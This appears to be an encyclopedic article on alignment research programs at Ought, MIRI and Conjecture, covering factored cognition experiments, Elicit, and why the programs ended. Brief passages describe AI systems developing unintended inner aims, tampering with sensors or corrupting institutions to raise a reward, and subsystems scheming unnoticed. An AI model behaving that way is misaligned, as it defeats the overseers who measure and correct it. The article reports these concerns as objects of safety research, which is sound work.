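# Unconventional AI alignment research programs that stalled, changed course or closed

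## What these programs were and how a research program ends

Between 2013 and 2026, three small organizations tried to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe through approaches that most of the field did not pursue. Ought, a nonprofit, tested whether a group of people can solve a hard problem when each person sees only a small piece of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, had two programs. One was mathematical research on what it means for a system embedded in the world to reason, decide and pursue goals. In the other, which began in 2017 and stayed largely secret, MIRI looked for a new technical basis for AI. Conjecture, a company in London, planned to build AI from components that follow human-like reasoning steps. By 2026, all three organizations had moved on from this work or begun to close.

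### Alignment, and two ways of working on it

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The paper lists several things a system could align with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the person's preferences or interests, or moral values more broadly. These can easily conflict. For example, a system told to raise a company's sales could obey the instruction by defrauding customers, which nobody intended.

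A common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand the goals. Most current research deals only with behaviour, because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Today's leading AI systems owe their abilities to a procedure called gradient descent. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern language models, contains a huge number of adjustable values, its parameters. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that gives a high number when the network's output is bad and a low number when it is good. A computer then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this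 many times. One step looks like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) and $\eta$ for the step size. Developers choose the loss, the data and the general shape of the network, but not what the finished parameters compute, which is hard to find out afterwards.

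One broad approach to alignment accepts this procedure and tries to make its products safer. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes how developers encode people's preferences in a reward function, then update the model's parameters so that its outputs earn more reward. Research that assumes advanced AI will come from present machine-learning methods is called prosaic alignment. One argument for it is that researchers can start at once, because the methods already exist. Another is that if advanced AI arrives soon, it will probably come from these methods, and that is also the case in which early safety work matters most.

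The other way is to look for a different foundation. Nate Soares (2018), then head of MIRI, argued for this on its behalf in *2018 Update*. He thought an advanced system built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align in practice. He compared this to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced human brains that pursue what once went along with spreading genes, so people enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a system that scores well in training but has internal aims its developers didn't intend.

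The comparison gives a reason to expect trouble, but it is far from showing that no training method could avoid it, which would require ruling out every method anyone might invent. But supporters of prosaic alignment in the late 2010s had no ready method either, only research projects of unknown length. Anyone choosing between the two routes had to guess where progress was more likely.

### What set these programs apart

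MIRI departed furthest from standard practice. Its 2017 program sought new foundations for optimization, the search for solutions that score well, as an alternative to gradient descent. In a 2018 post, Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would find the work of academic interest at best, and conceded that its algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon. The same post announced a policy, "nondisclosed by default", of keeping results internal unless someone specifically decided to publish them, so outsiders had little to judge the program by.

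MIRI's older line of research, agent foundations, studied problems that arise however engineers build an AI system, so it didn't compete with machine learning. These problems concerned reasoners that are smaller than the world they are in and have to reason about themselves. The program's first written agenda dates from 2014.

Ought's case was different because its staff expected machine learning to do the work eventually. Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018) describes factored cognition, the splitting of a hard question into small pieces, each of which someone can supervise without knowing the big picture. Ought wanted to know whether this works, but *What we do and why* (2019) explains that the models of the day could not yet do open-ended reasoning, so Ought took the unusual step of testing the idea with people instead. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* notes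 that the experiments involved no machine learning. They were meant to inform two proposals for training AI: amplification, which builds a strong problem-solver out of many calls to a weaker one, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing answers before a judge.

Using people let Ought examine an assumption behind those proposals years before it could have done so with models. But the work was slow. In an earlier *Progress update* (July 2018), the staff admitted that they should already have run a basic experiment with several users, and they planned one with about five participants. Ought also found that even skilled participants sometimes misread a text or a question, so a wrong answer might reflect a moment's inattention rather than a flaw in the method.

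Conjecture's program fell somewhere in between. In *Conjecture: 2 Years*, Connor Leahy (2024), the company's chief executive, described cognitive emulation, or CoEm, as a hybrid of language models and ordinary software. The plan was to break a task into primitive steps, get the system to perform each step without error, and then combine the steps. Gradient descent would still produce some of the parts. Leahy also defined "control" and "alignment" more narrowly than usual. By "control" he meant building systems whose abilities and limits are known and which do exactly what they are told, and by "alignment" he meant building systems that want what people want. Conjecture was working on control, which counts as alignment research under the broader definition used above.

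### Three kinds of ending

A program stalls when work slows without anyone deciding that it should. MIRI's 2017 program stalled before its leaders acted. At the end of 2019 the institute reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's strategy update (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. Some staff left and some turned to other experiments, but others tried to rescue the work, and MIRI kept supporting it on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022.

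A program changes course when its staff and money move to another aim. Ought began by testing a hypothesis with human participants and later built Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models. In September 2023 the board of Ought (2023) announced that Ought had sold its intellectual property to a new company, also named Elicit, and transferred most of its staff there. The board called this the best way to pursue Ought's mission, which had changed little even though the research question had changed a good deal.

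Winding down means the team or organization closes. In February 2024 Leahy wrote that Conjecture was "all in" on cognitive emulation, after many months of dead ends on other ideas. In March 2026 he announced that the Conjecture project was ending, and left to become US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI.

A program can go through more than one of these outcomes. MIRI's agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and the institute made no effort to expand it. The team closed in 2024.

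MIRI carried on, as it had through earlier changes of plan. According to its chief executive's strategy update, its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they believed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built up communities concerned with existential risk. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, began the engineering-heavy program in 2017, and changed strategy again in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives public communication and policy change as the new top priority.

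Researchers can keep working on a program's ideas after leaving the organization that ran it. When the agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024, MIRI said the team's members would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured a grant, but was going back to research anyway.

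Ought's idea survived after its experiments and, for practical purposes, the organization itself had ended. Ought's board expected minimal operations for the next few years. Its staff had earlier described their whole approach as built around reasoning steps that humans endorse, and saw Elicit as a good fit for it. Elicit still describes its mission as scaling up good reasoning. But an idea's survival is weak evidence that it is right. Demski's persistence shows conviction. Elicit's users show that researchers want help with papers, but this doesn't establish that split-up reasoning can keep a powerful AI honest.

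### Who pays for such work

Philanthropic foundations give away the money of a few very wealthy donors. The largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which was the biggest supporter MIRI named for 2020. Regranting funds collect donations and distribute them through grantmakers. One such fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, supported Ought and later Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers that Conjecture hosted. Individual donors give directly, sometimes to projects they are involved in. The researcher Paul Christiano, for example, gave money to Ought, suggested a strategy for its experiments and later sat on its board. Venture investors buy a share of a company and hope for a return. The EA Forum's entry on Conjecture names Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried among that company's backers. Government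 agencies also fund alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* mentions the £15 million Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute.

Research programs do not always end for lack of money. By the winter of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in the research, though they could still pay for it. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because donors had already given so much that year and partly because it had no settled plan to present.

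### Timeline

Ought's experiments overlapped with MIRI's 2017 program. Conjecture started after MIRI's leaders had given up on that program. Refine ran for one cohort, and Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reviewed it a few weeks later.

| Date | Organization | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | MIRI | Makes agent foundations its main focus |
| 2014 | MIRI | Publishes its first research agenda |
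| 2017 | MIRI | Starts a second, engineering-heavy program |
| July 2018 | Ought | Plans its first experiments with several participants |
| November 2018 | MIRI | Explains its policy of nondisclosure by default |
| March 2019 | Ought | Switches from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers |
| December 2020 | MIRI | Reports that the 2017 program has largely failed |
| March 2022 | Conjecture | Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour found the company |
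| August to October 2022 | Conjecture | Hosts the first cohort of Refine |
| 2023 | MIRI | Puts policy and communications ahead of research |
| September 2023 | Ought | Announces the spin-off of Elicit |
| February 2024 | Conjecture | Commits fully to cognitive emulation |
| June 2024 | MIRI | Parts ways with its agent foundations team |
| March 2026 | Conjecture | Leahy announces that the project is drawing to a close |

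### Four questions for each case

Four questions make these programs comparable. What was the hypothesis? What was tested? What was learned? Why did the work stop?

A research program's hypothesis is what must be true for the program to make AI safer, but the test of it is often much narrower. Ought hoped to help with questions as open as which policies would curb climate change. In its 2019 experiments, a judge consulted one honest and one dishonest expert to work out what a critic thought of a music album. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Success in these experiments would have been encouraging, but it would have left Ought a long way from its goal.

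A research program can fail without its researchers knowing why. In 2020, Soares did not know whether MIRI's program had failed because the team carried it out badly, because the subject is inherently hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. Each explanation would have different implications for a researcher considering another attempt.

A program may stop for reasons that have little to do with its hypothesis, so the two should be considered separately. MIRI's leaders gave up on the 2017 program partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left before advanced AI, but a slow program can still rest on a sound theory. MIRI turned to policy in 2023 partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were stronger than expected and the public was more willing than expected to hear about extinction risk, neither of which was a finding about the mathematics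 of agents.

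## Ought's factored cognition experiments, 2017 to 2019

Ought's factored cognition experiments were based on the hypothesis that many people who each see only a small piece of a problem can together match an expert. The hypothesis came from Paul Christiano's work on iterated amplification. If it is true, developers could train AI on small tasks that people can check and still end up with a system that does expert work.

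### Iterated amplification

A model that imitates people well will be about as capable as the people it imitates. Iterated amplification is an attempt to get past that limit without giving up human supervision. It starts with a person, $H$, and an AI assistant, $A_0$, that answers simple questions roughly as the person would. In the amplification step, the person takes a harder question, splits it up, gives the pieces to copies of the assistant and combines their answers. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to give those combined answers directly. The person then tackles still harder questions with the new assistant, and so on:

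$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

If the person asks two sub-questions each time, every round roughly doubles the number of workers whose combined work the assistant imitates. Nobody has to employ that many workers, because the trained assistant answers directly.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, set out the safety argument in his talk *Factored Cognition* (2018). When developers train a system only on its results, they cannot see what it is trying to do. A system that learned from recorded human reasoning could reach a bad outcome only through a series of steps people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a much better starting point.

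In later comments on the talk, Stuhlmüller pointed out a gap in the argument. The distilled assistant learns to reproduce the tree's answers, not the reasoning behind them, since the full tree would usually be too large to imitate step by step. Developers would still have to verify that the network was behaving as the tree would, perhaps by examining its internals. Stuhlmüller also wrote that factored cognition is a research question, not an alignment method in itself. Even if people can split up hard problems, someone has to turn that into a training method, and the result has to compete with ordinarily trained systems. Otherwise there would be a strong incentive to use the ordinary systems.

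### One question, step by step

In Ought's design, each worker gets a workspace containing a single question. The worker can write notes, reply, or ask sub-questions, which go to other workers in their own workspaces. A time budget limits the size of the resulting tree of questions. Workers share long documents through pointers, which are links they can open or pass on, so a question can refer to a whole book without including its text.

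In a question-and-answer session in 2022, Ought's staff used the question "Was this a double-blind study?" as an example. A medical trial is double-blind if neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. The table applies the staff's sub-questions to an imaginary trial in which patients took identical pills but the doctors knew which were real.

| Worker | Question | What the worker sees | Answer sent back |
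|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was this a double-blind study? | A pointer to the paper, then the answers from workers 2 and 7 | No, only the participants were blinded |
| 2 | Were the participants blinded? | A pointer to the paper, then the answers from workers 3 and 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Was there a placebo? | A pointer to the paper, then the answer from worker 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Which paragraphs relate to placebos? | Pointers to the paragraphs, then the answer from worker 5 | Paragraph 12 |
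| 5 | Does this paragraph state there was a placebo? | Paragraph 12 | Yes, with the relevant phrase |
| 6 | Did the participants know if they were in the placebo group? | The passage on how the trial assigned its patients | No |
| 7 | Were the researchers blinded? | The passage on the doctors' role | No |

Workers pass questions down the tree and answers back up. Worker 5 reads one paragraph without knowing why placebos matter. Worker 1 receives two short answers, applies the definition of double-blind and replies. Together, the workers have answered a question about the paper, although none of them has read all of it.

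It could also miss a flaw in the trial. If the real pill tasted bitter, patients might have guessed which group they were in. Someone who read the whole paper carefully could notice this, but worker 6 may never see the passage about taste, and a worker who does see it may have no reason to mention it.

Trees grow quickly. If every worker above the bottom level asks $b$ sub-questions and there are $d$ levels below the root, the number of workspaces is

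$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

A tree with four levels below the root has 31 workspaces if each question is split into two sub-questions, and 781 if each is split into five. At 15 minutes per workspace, the larger tree takes about 195 hours of work. Stuhlmüller accepted enormous trees in theory, because distillation would eventually replace them with an approximation that took far less computation, but Ought's human participants had to do the work by hand.

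Any computer program can, in principle, run as a tree of this kind. Derek Elkins, an Ought engineer, demonstrated this in 2018 with a small programming language. After a person had worked through two short expressions, the system could use the recorded steps to evaluate every other expression in the language automatically. So the open question was whether people can find the right way to split a problem when each has only a few minutes. Stuhlmüller thought an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook would be especially hard, because a student who gets that far has spent weeks building up concepts. He was unsure how a crowd of strangers could do the same in 15-minute pieces.

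### Reading questions and relay programming

By July 2018, Ought had built prototype software but had tried it only informally, with single users. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions with its question-tree app, Mosaic, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

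In its December 2018 update, Ought reported that participants solved "a few" of the problems they attempted in these sessions, but gave no success rate. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought blamed the time limit for most of the failures and was confident that the group could learn to solve such questions reliably, but it never published a test of that prediction. It concluded in the update that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

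Ought learned from the sessions how to run better ones. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so the staff came to prefer limiting how much text each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters. They also added "oracles", participants with full information who answered the easy sub-questions directly so the others could focus on the parts where splitting the problem might fail.

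Ought's other experiment that autumn was a relay, which Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that need some code. Each player had ten minutes, then left their notes and code for someone who had not seen the problem before. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

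The relays solved four of 40 problems. Ought's 2018 update lists 98 users, 281 turns and about 47 hours of work, while the later write-up gives 103 volunteers and 48 hours. The average problem got seven turns, or about 70 minutes, so many relays would have run out of time even if the handovers had not slowed them.

The longest relay ran to 41 players and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that no player could find in ten minutes. Players also failed to solve another problem, although their answer was off by only about one part in a hundred million. One participant recalled that some documents were ten pages long and took the whole turn to read. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

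The relay was a poor test of factored cognition, so its result of four out of 40 is weak evidence about the approach. Players saw the whole problem and worked one after another, whereas a question tree gives people separate pieces. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, even with unlimited time. The experiment also lacked a proper comparison with people working normally. Goldhaber later said there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have been at fault.

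### Honest and misleading experts

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation, in which participants produce an answer piece by piece, to factored evaluation, in which they judge an answer piece by piece. For example, a participant would decide which of two proposed lists of all the nouns in a sentence was better, instead of writing the list.

Ought switched to factored evaluation for several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild their abilities from tiny steps. Generating answers had also required extremely large trees. Finally, developers can train a model to imitate a record of people solving a problem, but if the model can't copy it exactly, they also need to know which of its imperfect attempts is better. Factored evaluation scores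 the attempts, and developers can use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

The new experiments were games about album reviews, in which a judge limited to 650 characters had to choose between an honest expert's answer and a dishonest expert's. Both experts had read the full review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which a different judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest. This continued until a judge chose without asking any more questions. Experts could mislead in any way except by inventing quotations, so judges could rely on the quotations being real.

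By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week on the experiments. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It published no figure for how often judges picked the honest expert, so outsiders can't tell whether the judges did better than chance.

Part of the trouble was the size of the question trees. In one game, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months without reaching a decision. If every judge uses all six questions, a tree has 42 sub-questions within two levels of the root. Ought responded with a version in which the experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest.

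The staff had also expected good strategies to emerge as people played to win. Participants invented tactics, but many suited only album reviews and the rules of that particular game. Ought decided that its own employees should design the strategies. The researcher William Saunders suggested that each expert start by writing out a complete argument in a standard format, so that judges could check it piece by piece. Ought's last published experiment closely resembled this proposal.

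Besides running the human games, Ought tested whether machines could do some of the work. It used GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, to split factual questions into simpler ones and look up the answers on Google. The system answered about 30% of a standard set of questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as the number of cells in a tiny frog, the model's way of splitting the problem matched a person's 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising. An earlier project on predicting people's considered judgments from their quick ones had gone worse, taking about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for what Ought described as relatively little scientific gain.

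### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

Ought (2020) published its most complete results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Evans announced on the forum LessWrong. The experiment used 51 film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read each review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, and another expert chose quotations to rebut it.

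Ought tested three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations, and different judges assessed different steps. Depth-2 arguments averaged 4.2 steps. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

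Altogether, the judges made 2,722 judgments. At depth 0 they were guessing, as they should have been. The results at each depth were as follows:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

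Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. The precision of 0.91 comes from only 11 accepted claims, 10 of which were true, and the method rejected 14 other true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

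The figures are also inflated, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. The best rule at depth 2 nearly gave the most sceptical judge a veto. When Ought instead used the median judgment and required it to be above 75%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.55. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they believed what they read, including most of the false claims.

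Ought acknowledged the other weaknesses. Its own employees had written the claims and had chosen ones that suited short arguments. Some depth-2 judges read more text than depth-1 judges, yet the results still did not show that depth 2 was better. This matters because factored cognition depends on larger trees achieving what smaller ones cannot.

The individual failures are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with quotations in which Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats". Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from the full review, but the evidence lay scattered across it and would not fit into a 200-character rebuttal. In Ought's notation, for a claim $S$, a quotation $q$ and the full text $t$, cases like this had

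$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

A judge who sees only $q$ can reason well and still be wrong. Ought suggested that larger trees might help, as might rebuttals that explain the context instead of only quoting, but it had not tried either. Other failures had little to do with splitting. Of 12 true claims that the method rejected under one set of rules, eight were rejected substantially because of mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments.

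### How small errors add up

Even very reliable workers can produce an unreliable tree. Take the 31 workspaces from the earlier example, and suppose that every answer must be right for the final answer to be right. If each worker is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole tree succeeds is

$$0.95^{31} \approx 0.20$$

One remedy is to give each question to several people and take a vote, which Ought began looking into in 2019. With three people per question, the majority is right about 99.3% of the time and the tree succeeds about 80% of the time. With five, it succeeds about 96% of the time, but requires 155 pieces of work instead of 31.

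Checking takes less work if the checkers are good. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong answers, never rejects a right one, and sends each wrong answer it catches back for another attempt. The tree then succeeds about 72% of the time, with roughly twice the original work. Parent workers in the tree can do some checking too, by asking again when they get contradictory answers.

All these figures assume that people make different mistakes. If 2% of the questions are misleading enough to fool everyone, voting cannot raise the tree's success rate above $0.98^{31}$, or about 53%. Ought's film experiment suggests that shared mistakes were common. For eight of the nine false claims that got through under one set of rules, judges had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. More judges with the same narrow view might well have overlooked the gap too.

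Ought's rule that every step must pass makes it harder for false claims to get through, but it also gives judges more chances to reject a true claim. If judges correctly pass a sound step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps passes only 66% of the time. Deeper trees need more accurate judgments at each step to accept true claims at the same rate.

### What the experiments were able to test

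In 2022, Ought's staff explained that when an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. Choosing the task was about as hard as designing the method. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought Ought had also set a demanding standard by looking for a version of the method that would support a case for safety if it worked. An experiment that fails to meet that standard does not test easier versions.

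Ought wanted to show that accuracy rose as trees got deeper while each judge's reading limit stayed the same, which would have been a convincing success. It hoped eventually to use depth-5 trees on whole collections of books, but stopped at depth 2, with texts of about a page. The experiments showed that isolated judges sometimes spot a bad step, but could not show whether the method would keep working on problems too large for any one person, which is where AI training would need it.

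Ought's staff deliberately kept the early experiments small. Stuhlmüller explained that they wanted good feedback on the design, which was changing from week to week, and that scaling up any earlier would have been a mistake. This was sensible as long as a larger test was coming, but Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, so the larger test never took place. A reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* later called the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the follow-up.

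Other researchers have tested related ideas, with mixed results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that counter-arguments did not improve people's answers when they had limited time with a text. This is discouraging for any scheme that relies on an honest expert to correct a judge misled by another expert, though the experiment did not divide the judging into smaller tasks. EleutherAI, a group that does open AI research, used decomposition to get the language model GPT-3 to do arithmetic it otherwise could not. But people already know how to break arithmetic into steps, and Ought faced the harder question of how to handle problems that people don't know how to break down.

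### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the experiments had failed exactly as anyone with experience of large companies should have expected. He argued that even when everyone in an organization means well, people spend much of their effort explaining things to each other and often discover late that they divided the work badly. Wentworth wrote the piece as a deliberately uncharitable rant and said his considered views were kinder.

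Wentworth argued that aligning AI by this method requires people to split nearly every problem that comes up along the way, and that a single sub-problem they cannot split without losing something crucial could ruin the result. He accepted that some problems split well, as assembly lines show, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about problems involving the real world.

He also expected very large trees to have a problem of their own, even if no worker had bad intentions. A few workers far down the tree might ignore their questions and send up an urgent, persuasive message. Because the workers above them pass on whatever seems most important, the messages that reach the top will be the ones that seem most important, whether or not they are true.

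As evidence, Wentworth cited a relay participant who remembered the shared notes as mostly useless. The participant recalled that players kept repeating each other's work until one person ignored the document and solved the problem alone. Wentworth thought the official write-up gave basically the same account, but Goldhaber and Evans also described relays in which players built on each other's work.

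Stuhlmüller replied with an objection to the format, because a one-sided rant leaves other people to correct its mistakes. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, questioned the comparison with companies, because economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organizations to their members' conflicting interests, whereas a tree made of copies of one AI would share a single set of goals. It could also have far more coordinators than any company. Wentworth answered that finding out what a task is worth, or who did it well, is hard even among people who trust each other. Another commenter supported him by describing a shared house during the pandemic, whose members trusted each other to report their infection risks honestly but argued for hours every week until they put a price on risk.

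Shah instead replied that an AI system needs to work out a good way of cooperating only once, because every copy can then use it, while a company has to train each new employee. Before anyone played the relay, he had guessed that one hard puzzle would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone, and he still thought factored cognition might work for AI. If both supporters and critics expected the relay to go badly, its result gives either side little reason to change its view.

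The comparison with companies is weaker than Wentworth made it sound, but not all the differences favour Ought. Employees have conflicting interests that copies of an AI might lack, but they also have months to learn about a project and can walk over to a colleague's desk, which Ought's isolated workers could not do. Wentworth accepted Shah's point that a method of cooperation could be worked out once and then copied. He added that if so much depended on this advantage, testing it with people should be a high priority, and he credited Ought as the only group he knew of that had tried anything like it.

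## How Ought turned from experiments to the research assistant Elicit

Ought changed course twice in the two years after its experiments ended. In 2020 it built a forecasting tool called Elicit, in which people did most of the thinking. In 2021 it turned Elicit into an assistant that used language models to do much of the work of reviewing scientific papers.

### The forecasting tool

The first version of Elicit was for judgmental forecasting, which relies on people's judgment because there is too little data for a statistical model. Users forecast quantities such as SpaceX's value in 2030 by giving probabilities for ranges of outcomes. Elicit drew the resulting curve, showed what else the numbers implied and kept earlier versions of the forecast for comparison.

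Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gave a practical reason and a research reason for working on forecasting. The practical reason was that most decisions involve a forecast. For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising has to estimate its revenue with and without the ads. The research reason was that nobody had a convincing way to train machines to do better than people on questions whose answers won't be known for years, because imitating people would not be enough and reinforcement learning needs quick feedback. Ought expected to need "yet unproven approaches" such as factored cognition, and saw forecasting as a place to try them.

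Ought intended Elicit to learn from the reasoning that users recorded in it. Elicit would at first suggest occasional sub-questions, and eventually a whole breakdown of the problem for the user to check. In 2020 Ought described itself as a "research-product hybrid" and was still working mostly with human experts.

### GPT-3 and the move to literature review

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. In an essay for the OECD, Ought's Byun and Stuhlmüller illustrated how much GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 by giving each model two definitions with their matching words, then a third definition with the word missing. GPT-3 supplied the right word, "catalyst", while GPT-2 wrote "A firestorm later".

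Ought kept working on forecasting for a while. In October 2020 it mentioned GPT-3 mainly as an example of what machine learning could do with plenty of data, which forecasters usually lack. That December, *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (jungofthewon, 2020) invited LessWrong readers to try new features that used GPT-3 to find datasets or split a vague query into sub-questions. These features were still meant to help forecasters with the early stages of their work.

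By March 2022, literature review had become Elicit's main use. Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) explained that literature synthesis had established methods, that people have to know what is already known before they can add to it, and that researchers wanted help with this more than anything else. That August, Ought said it had moved away from forecasting because a lack of good research held back many forecasters, and better forecasting software would not fix that.

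The founders gave a fuller account in April 2024 in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast. They had considered building a literature review tool at the start but rejected the idea because they expected many others to build one. After GPT-3 came out, they decided to make a general research assistant and asked people who signed up what they wanted. Most wanted help with literature review. Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, was nervous about the idea, but Andreas Stuhlmüller built a prototype in a weekend. The prototype often returned irrelevant claims from irrelevant papers, and the staff put printouts of its results on the wall to shame themselves into improving it.

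This account gives GPT-3 a bigger role in the decision than Ought's 2020 posts do, though those posts describe plans and might not show how the staff's thinking was changing. The founders also said in 2024 that a product affects people more directly than research, which someone else has to put into practice. In 2022, Ought had put more emphasis on how a product helped it choose what to study, after it had trouble finding fair tasks for the human experiments. Neither explanation includes a finding that factored cognition doesn't work.

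### Supervising the process or the outcome

Ought's case for Elicit as alignment work depends on the distinction between outcome-based and process-based supervision. Outcome-based supervision rewards an AI system for its final results, while process-based supervision trains or checks the individual steps of its reasoning.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the example of someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. An outcome-based developer could train a single network to go straight from the question to an answer, and reward answers that users rate highly. A process-based developer would have the system follow a procedure:

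1. Clarify which supplement and which benefit the person has in mind.
2. Search for studies.
3. Check whether each study involved similar people, whether it was a randomized trial and how likely it is to be biased.
4. Discard the studies that fail and summarize the rest, or loosen the question and search again if none are left.

A user can't tell from the final answer whether iron will help, so answers that merely sound right may get high ratings. But someone can check whether a study was randomized. Ought thought such checks would matter most for questions such as the long-term effects of a policy, where developers have few or no outcomes to train on.

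The argument about dangerous AI is similar. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward something measurable that roughly tracks it. A capable enough system might find it easier to raise the measurement by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing good work. Ought hoped to avoid this by building systems from parts whose roles people understand, and judging each part only on how well it fills its role.

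Ought acknowledged that competition would work against this plan. Adjusting all the parts together to improve a final score nearly always raises it, but the parts stop doing the separate jobs that made them understandable. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems, then abandoned them for networks trained end to end. Ought meant Elicit to test whether process-based systems could compete, and to build the necessary skills before trouble with advanced AI made people want them.

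### Doubts about the connection to alignment

Some people in the field doubted that Elicit had much to do with alignment, including one forum commenter who thought it looked impressive. An Ought co-founder replied that Elicit continued the earlier experiments with language models in place of people, and would show whether decomposition could keep up with end-to-end training. The co-founder also said that better research tools would help people working on AI policy and other subjects where success is hard to measure. Any good research tool would offer that second benefit, so the case for Elicit as alignment research depends on the first argument.

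In the discussion of *The spectrum*, a commenter on Ought's post suggested that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent on specifying the desired outcome than on designing complicated processes. Another worried that the parts of a process-based system could themselves be misaligned. Ought answered that the parts would be smaller models, which are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that narrow tasks are easier to test. This answer is reasonable as long as small models can do the work.

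Another worry was that a tool for general reasoning would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Ought replied that if Elicit were useful enough to do that, it should be just as useful for safety research, but admitted that Elicit was not yet serving safety researchers very well. Even equal help might leave safety further behind, for example if developers can turn new ideas into stronger models faster than safety researchers can make those models safe.

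Ought also saw a tension in its plan. It might learn nothing about alignment from building the features users wanted most, and the best way to fix a problem with the product might sometimes be to use a bigger model.

### Iterated decomposition

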